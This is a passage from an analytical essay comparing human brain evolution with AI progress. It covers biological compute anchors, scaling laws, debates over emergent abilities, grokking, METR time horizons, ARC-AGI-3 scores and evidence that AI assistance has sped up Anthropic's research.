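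Pope is therefore right that AI has no hidden reserve of capability of the same kind and size as the one culture released in humans, though Byrnes is right that it could still have a different one. Neither gives much support to an overnight jump. Byrnes bets that the change will be more gradual than a single training run, and mentions perhaps a couple of years. He illustrates the human transition with an imaginary designer who returns after 100,000 years and is astonished by modern life, but someone who had watched the whole time would have seen most of the change happen slowly.

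### What limits the size of brains and models

Hominins could evolve larger brains only if they could get enough food to support them, and a baby's head had to fit through its mother's pelvis. Human brains do most of their growing after birth, which partly avoids the limit set by the pelvis but leaves children helpless for years. A long childhood also means that more young die before adulthood, as Shulman's calculation about small mammals showed.

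Gros, a physicist at Goethe University in Frankfurt, uses AI scaling laws to suggest another limit. In his account, the total compute C needed to train a network grows as the square of its number of parameters N:

C ∝ N²

Gros reasons that if a standard brain takes 15 years to train, a brain twice as large would need 2² = 4 times as long, or 60 years. Its owner would end up with greater abilities but would do worse than other people for the first 40 or 50 years, because a network's performance often stays fairly flat for much of its training and rises late. Natural selection may therefore not have favored such a brain. Gros calls this a hypothesis and allows that energy demands or other limits may have determined brain size instead.

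The calculation treats compute as if it were time. Compute grows with the square of a network's size because a network twice as large needs about twice as many examples and does twice as much work on each. A brain with twice as many synapses would therefore need four times the compute, but it presumably also does about twice as much computation per second, so it would need only twice the time, or 30 years.

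Even 30 years is hard to reconcile with how people develop. The novelist Ivan Turgenev's brain reportedly weighed about 2,000 grams and Anatole France's about 1,000, but nobody suggests that Turgenev took twice as long to grow up. Old age may have shrunk France's brain, and within one species, brain weight is a poor guide to the number of neurons. But differences between species don't fit either, since human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, while human childhood is less than twice as long. The scaling law for training a network may not apply to brains, because they don't start from random connections as networks do.

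Gros's idea is more useful for showing how differently the limits work in AI. A developer can do four times as much training in about the same time by using four times as many chips, as long as the chips can exchange data quickly enough. A child can't fit four childhoods' worth of learning into one. Developers can also use more energy. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years, while David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, more than 360 times as much.

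AI developers are limited by money, chips, electricity and data. Under the square law, a model ten times as large needs a hundred times the compute, which raises the cost of a training run from $10 million to $1 billion. These limits usually ease over several years, as companies raise money and build power stations and chip factories. Even so, developers can increase compute tenfold between one model and the next, while hominin brains took more than a million years to double in size. Successive models can therefore differ more than successive hominin species did, even if ability rises smoothly with scale.

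### Biology as a measure of compute

The best-known attempt to turn these comparisons into a forecast is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI, or AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. She used several "biological anchors", two of which match the two levels of Byrnes's picture.

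The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At about 10^15 operations per second for 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, it comes to 10^24 operations. The evolution anchor is the computation done by the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary past. Cotra estimated that together they performed about 10^25 operations per second for about 10^16 seconds, or 10^41 operations in total. She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5 percent and the evolution anchor 10 percent. She gave most of the remaining weight to anchors in between, including one based on genome size.

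The largest training runs reached the lifetime anchor by the end of 2021, but the models they produced, though they wrote fluent text, were not close to transformative. So no threshold appeared when training compute matched that of a human lifetime. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the largest runs of 2025 used several hundred times as much compute. One likely reason no threshold appeared is that present methods learn less from each example than people do, as Sutskever argues. Another is that the anchor leaves out what evolution had already built into the brain.

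No one has come near the evolution anchor. Reaching it from the 2025 level would take about 20 more years of fivefold annual growth in compute. The anchor served mainly as a rough ceiling, on the reasoning that engineers with as much compute as evolution should be able to match what a blind process achieved. AI has since advanced so far on a tiny fraction of that compute that the ceiling is little help in predicting timing. The estimate also leaves out the compute needed to simulate the world the animals lived in and ignores the observation selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom examined.

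Cotra originally forecast a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Yudkowsky had objected in 2021 that machines use compute so differently from brains and evolution that forecasters can't use biological compute totals to predict when AI will arrive. His objection has some force because the biological anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, so a forecast depends mostly on which level of the biological process the forecaster chooses.

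### How each difference affects sudden gains

The differences do not all change the likelihood of a sudden gain in the same direction. In the table, "more likely" means that the difference makes a sudden gain more likely in AI than we would expect from the human case alone.

| Difference | Human evolution | AI | Sudden gains in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on what training taught | Most learning died with the learner until culture preserved some of it | Developers copy the parameters whole | Less likely, because there is no comparable reserve to release |
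| Learning after training | People keep learning for life and can teach others | Much of what a model works out in use disappears | More likely, if developers find a cheap way to keep it |
| Existing knowledge | The first speakers had little to learn from others | Models start with a large part of what people have written | Less likely up to the level of human knowledge; no clear effect beyond it |
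| Feedback | A few bits per lifetime | A direction for every parameter at each step | Faster progress, but no clear effect on abruptness |
| Changes of design | Small, blind changes, with every intermediate animal able to survive | Researchers can replace a design outright | More likely |
| Growth in size | Brain size took over a million years to double | Compute can rise tenfold between models | More likely between successive models, though scaling laws may give warning |
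| Training time | Larger brains may need longer childhoods | More chips can shorten a run | More likely, because developers can test a much larger model without waiting decades |
| Improving the learner itself | Humans could not redesign their own brains | AI systems can help with AI research | More likely, if their contribution overtakes that of human researchers |

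## Sudden and gradual gains in AI systems

Researchers who train and test networks of different sizes have found both smooth improvement and abrupt change. Their experiments are direct evidence about AI systems, whereas human evolution is only indirect evidence.

### Smooth loss curves

Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), trained language models of many sizes and found that loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of text and the amount of compute. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponent for compute was about 0.05.

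In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the Chinchilla result, which included a more detailed formula for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

*Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains the three terms. The first is the loss of an ideal model, which isn't zero because nobody can fully predict what people will write next. The second is the error from the network's limited size, and the third is the error from limited training text.

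DeepMind's Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla used only slightly more compute, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and the formula gives 1.94. At that lower loss, Chinchilla assigned the correct next token a probability about 6 percent higher on average. It also beat Gopher on most tests of ability. Developers could therefore get a better model from almost the same compute by training a smaller model on more data.

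The formula also shows that the slope of a scaling law depends on how researchers define it. If developers divide their compute well, the loss above 1.69 falls with an exponent of about 0.15, three times the one Kaplan and colleagues reported. The difference arises mostly because their law described the whole loss, with no floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that slopes also differ between experimental regimes, and treats each law as a local description of the data rather than a universal theorem.

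### Abilities that small models lack

Lower loss is useful to developers only if it brings abilities that people want, and those abilities have often improved much less smoothly than loss. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, researchers can't predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

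Arithmetic in GPT-3 is a typical example of a sudden gain. The second-largest version of the model, with 13 billion parameters, solved fewer than 10 percent of three-digit addition problems, while the largest, with 175 billion, solved about 80 percent. On many other tests, models did no better than guessing up to a certain size, then improved quickly as they got larger.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from the metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument, all-or-nothing scores such as exact match can jump while the probability of each correct token rises smoothly. For example, a model might have to get all ten steps of a problem right to receive any credit.

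| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises from 5 to 9.9, while the last column rises from almost zero to 90 percent. The same arithmetic explains why small improvements in copying are so valuable to a culture. A small test makes the change look even sharper, because a model with a success rate of 0.1 percent will probably get all 100 questions wrong, and researchers will conclude that it lacks the ability.

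Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the creators of BIG-Bench had already found that the abrupt leaps disappeared when they used smoother metrics that gave partial credit.

The metric alone doesn't make a jump very steep, though. If the error on each step starts at 50 percent and halves with every tenfold increase in compute, the chance of a correct ten-step answer rises from 0.1 percent to 6, 26, 52, 73 and then 85 percent over five such increases. This S-shaped curve looks like a jump mainly when researchers have tested only two or three model sizes.

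The critique also doesn't settle which metric matters. A program that is 90 percent correct may not run, so its user cares about exact match. If per-step accuracy is predictable, forecasters should also be able to predict when models will write working programs, but they have to know in advance which smoothly improving quantity to track and how many steps the task requires.

### Thresholds that survive a smoother metric

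*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) responds that some of the smooth metrics measure the wrong thing. One earlier analysis used the probability a model assigns to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. That probability can rise even if the probabilities of the wrong options rise just as much, in which case the model is no better at telling the correct option from the wrong ones.

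They made a similar objection to the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. A model that always puts 100 percent on the first of four options scores 1.5 on average if the correct option is in a random position, while one that always gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75. The score can therefore halve even if a model has learned nothing about the questions.

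Du and colleagues proposed plotting ability against pre-training loss instead of model size. They found that on some tasks, models performed at chance level until their loss fell below a certain value. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point".

This is good evidence for thresholds, but a threshold need not be a phase change. A model could start to perform better than chance at a particular loss and then improve gradually. Loss falls slowly and predictably with compute, so developers who knew the threshold for a task could estimate roughly when a model would reach it.

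### Abrupt changes inside a network

The clearest phase changes in language models happen during training rather than between models of different sizes. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied components called induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that the same word will follow it this time. If "Katja Grace" appears in an article and "Katja" appears again later, the head raises the probability that the next word is "Grace".

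To measure this skill, the researchers compared a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. A model that uses earlier text well should predict later tokens better. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15. It rose to about 0.4 as induction heads formed, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and changed little after that. That window would be less than 1 percent of a training run as long as GPT-3's. The metric critique does not apply here, because loss is a continuous measure and the overall loss curve also had a visible bump at that point.

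Models with only one layer did not go through this change, because an induction head needs two steps in sequence. First, an attention head, a component that lets the model draw on earlier words, labels each word with the one before it. Then a second head in a later layer searches for that label. When the researchers modified the architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models went through the change too. This is the closest AI counterpart to Granger's idea that adding one more component of the same kind can make a new computation possible. But two-layer models are far smaller than any that developers sell, so the result does not show that more thresholds of this kind lie ahead.

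Grokking is a second example. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on arithmetic puzzles in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. On one puzzle, a network answered nearly all its training examples correctly within 1,000 steps but stayed close to chance on new examples for about 100,000 steps. Its accuracy on new examples then rose, and was almost perfect after about a million steps.

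In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed such a network. It had learned to add by turning numbers into angles and combining them with trigonometric identities. Traces of this method built up steadily well before scores on new examples improved. During that time the network also relied on memorized answers, which interfered with the general method. Training included a penalty on large parameters, which gradually removed the memorized answers because storing them took larger parameters than the general method did. The sudden rise in test scores therefore had a gradual cause, but the researchers could measure it only once they knew which method to look for. Grokking is most dramatic when a small network sees the same few examples thousands of times, unlike in ordinary pre-training.

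Smooth loss curves can hide many abrupt changes. Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a network learns skills one at a time, starting with those needed most often. If the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k², the skills missing from a model that has learned the first n account for a share of uses proportional to about 1/n. Going from 1,000 skills to 2,000 therefore halves the remaining error. The total error follows a smooth power law even if the model learns each skill in an instant. This fits a popular suggestion, described in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), that the power laws in loss come from power laws already present in the data, such as the frequencies of words. But researchers still disagree about where scaling laws come from.

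### The same model trained ten times

A model's random starting parameters depend on a number called the seed. Developers rarely train a large model with more than one seed because of the cost, so they don't know how much of a jump is due to luck.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models of the same size with different random seeds. On some tasks, the models fell into two clusters, one that succeeded and one that failed, with few in between. The proportion that succeeded rose continuously with model size. Suppose 10 percent of runs learn a skill at one size, 40 percent at the next and 90 percent at the one after. If a developer trains a single model at each size, the most likely result is two failures followed by a success, which looks like a threshold.

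Zhao and colleagues also found this pattern with continuous loss metrics. They agree with Wei and colleagues that a model can differ sharply from a smaller one, but attribute the difference to a gradual change in probability. They found that the split into two clusters could appear abruptly at a certain size, but this happened well before most runs succeeded, so a developer who trained several copies would have some warning.

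*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links this randomness to the attention patterns a model learns. The study used Pythia, a family of openly available models, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Abilities appeared sharply and at unpredictable times in training, when a model learned the patterns that the task required. The largest of these models has less than 1/400 as many parameters as GPT-3, so it isn't clear whether luck matters as much in the biggest models.

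If it does, the human case is weaker evidence about thresholds, because the human lineage is like one training run at one size. Nobody knows whether most ape lineages with brains that large would have developed language or only one in a hundred.

Attempts to predict jumps have had mixed results. OpenAI used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems by tracking the average logarithm of that rate, which changes more smoothly than the rate itself. But on a task called hindsight neglect, in which a model judges whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, models had been getting worse with size until GPT-4 reversed the trend. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller size than usual, and used the shift to estimate the size at which it would appear without the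 extra training. In some cases, this worked for models with up to four times as much compute, which gives useful warning but is a smaller increase than the one between many successive generations of models.

### Whether AI found a different slope

Progress had already sped up by one prominent measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, when Sutskever predicted in December 2024 that researchers would find something new to scale. The index combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

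In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reported that the best score had grown about 90 percent faster since April 2024, rising about 15 points a year instead of about 8. The estimated break came eight months before the talk and five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The date is imprecise because the method estimates a single breakpoint, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous.

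A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress. The researchers fitted each curve to early data and checked how well it predicted the results of later models. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, and two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described it best. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

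Using data through September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6. In September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was almost 5 points above the line for other models, equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate. After that jump, the leading models improved at a steady pace for two years.

It is unclear whether the newest result fits this line, because Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, lists it at 174. Epoch's September trend predicted about 168 for that week, with a 90 percent interval reaching almost to 174. But GPT-4's score fell from 126 in the September data to 122 in Globaia's November chart, so the new score can't be compared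 directly with the old forecast.

A straight line on this index also doesn't prove that the underlying capability is growing steadily. The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same size as the one from 115 to 130. Different modelling assumptions would stretch some parts of the scale and could turn the line into a curve.

### Doubling times

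METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a measure with more natural units. Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on a range of tasks and then gave the tasks to AI models (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). For each model, METR fits a curve of success rate against the time people need. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a two-hour time horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

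The table shows how fast this horizon has grown, depending on the period.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| From 2023, with data to April 2026 | 129 days | 7 times |
| From 2024, in METR's table of January 2026 | 89 days | 17 times |

The shortest doubling time is the least reliable. METR calculated it before a March 2026 correction that lowered the time horizons of recent models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours after the correction, down from about 14.5. METR also had few tasks hard enough for such a model. Understanding AI points out that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability, so part of the recent acceleration could be a statistical artifact. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current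 tasks.

### A trend over time is not a scaling law

These breaks could be read as the steeper line that Sutskever hoped for. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* cites research by Whitfill and colleagues, who found that training compute had grown by a factor of three to four a year, about as fast as time horizons grew in the long-run trend. If horizons follow a power law in compute, the exponent in that trend was about 1. If compute kept growing at the same rate, the faster horizon growth in the table would imply an exponent between 1.6 and 2.3.

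This calculation attributes all the gains over those years to compute, but developers also improved their data, training methods and software tools, and let models calculate for longer. To measure a scaling law, researchers would have to hold the method fixed and vary only the scale, as Kaplan and colleagues did. The steep hominin line also mixes the effect of size with change over time.

The main change in method was the rise of reasoning models. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and the models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. On a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems on average, while OpenAI's o1 solved 74 percent. When o1 made 64 attempts at each problem and gave its most common answer, it solved 83 percent. This 9-point gain came entirely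 from inference-time compute and was small for so much extra computation. The 62-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 came from both the new training and the longer reasoning, and these scores don't show how much each contributed.

Epoch AI could not separate these causes for the wider trend either, because developers increased reinforcement learning, inference-time compute and written reasoning within the same few months. One hint is that its fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for this test, so it could have missed an acceleration. But the three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers, so the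 change may be much smaller in fields such as law or management.

The faster growth may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* considers a case in which growth slows in 2026 and returns in 2027 to the old doubling time of seven months. After two years of doubling every three and a half months, models would still have time horizons about ten times as long as under the old trend. Developers would have gained roughly two years of progress without increasing compute any faster than before. On the brain-size chart, this would resemble a move to a higher grade more than a lasting change of slope.

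### A score that rose from under 1 to over 60 percent

The most abrupt-looking gains of 2026 have been on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March. It places a model in simple games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People with no preparation had solved all the games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best AI score of 0.37 percent at launch, which a later revision raised to 0.50 percent.

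| Model | Released in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

Alberto Romero's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* give the scores for the middle models, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's.

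The metric exaggerates part of this rise. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. Halving the number of actions therefore quadruples the score: a model that takes three times as many actions as a person scores 11 percent, and one that takes one and a half times as many scores 44 percent. But the formula doesn't account for the very low scores of early 2026. ARC Prize planned to stop a model once it had used five times as many actions as a person, so the lowest score for a finished level would be 4 percent. Models that averaged less than 1 percent must have failed to finish most levels, so the later models did learn to finish games that earlier ones could not.

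Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember. Some sudden gains come from a harness that lets a model use abilities it already has. The official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a setup that kept the reasoning and summarized older material when space ran short. According to The Decoder, this raised the model's score from 7.8 to 38.3 percent. Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with a different harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave both figures in late October.

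Developers may also have trained for this kind of puzzle. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness, a private collection of similar games, than on ARC-AGI-3. When a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. This suggests that its general puzzle-solving improved less than its ARC-AGI-3 score did, though it doesn't show that Anthropic trained on the test.

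Between March and July, the record on this one benchmark rose about sixtyfold, while the Epoch index rose by only a few points. One would expect this if AI systems gain particular skills quickly and at different times, while the average over many skills rises steadily.

### AI speeding up its own development

The strongest evidence for a further acceleration comes from internal data at one company, Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining the data, which included results for unreleased models, and published its findings on 5 November. METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The rate rose from about 15 points a year to about 29, according to Globaia.

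Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, mostly to assist human researchers, but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

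Anthropic found no sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI, according to its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report published with the model in September. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the card. METR's central figures do not contradict either finding. If the total speed-up is about 2 times and AI accounts for 80 percent of the gain, AI alone speeds up progress by about 1.7 or 1.8 times. METR also had data on newer models.

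The finding may differ from Epoch's steady line because Anthropic trailed its competitors in 2025 and then caught up, which would make its own scores rise faster than those of the best models overall. When METR included other companies' models, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR notes that this figure could be too low, because earlier models from other companies may have been better tuned to these benchmarks. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could see a single step, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

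Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who worked with Kaplan on the 2020 scaling laws, wrote on X that publishing it "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". He also wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In informal polls, employees had estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight, partly because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

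A year of data from one company is too little to show whether AI assistance gave Anthropic a one-time increase in speed or whether the gains will compound, with each better model speeding up work on the next. If the increase was one-time, 2027 will bring roughly two years of progress at the earlier rate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put METR's estimate into its own model of compounding gains and got four to five years of progress in 2027.
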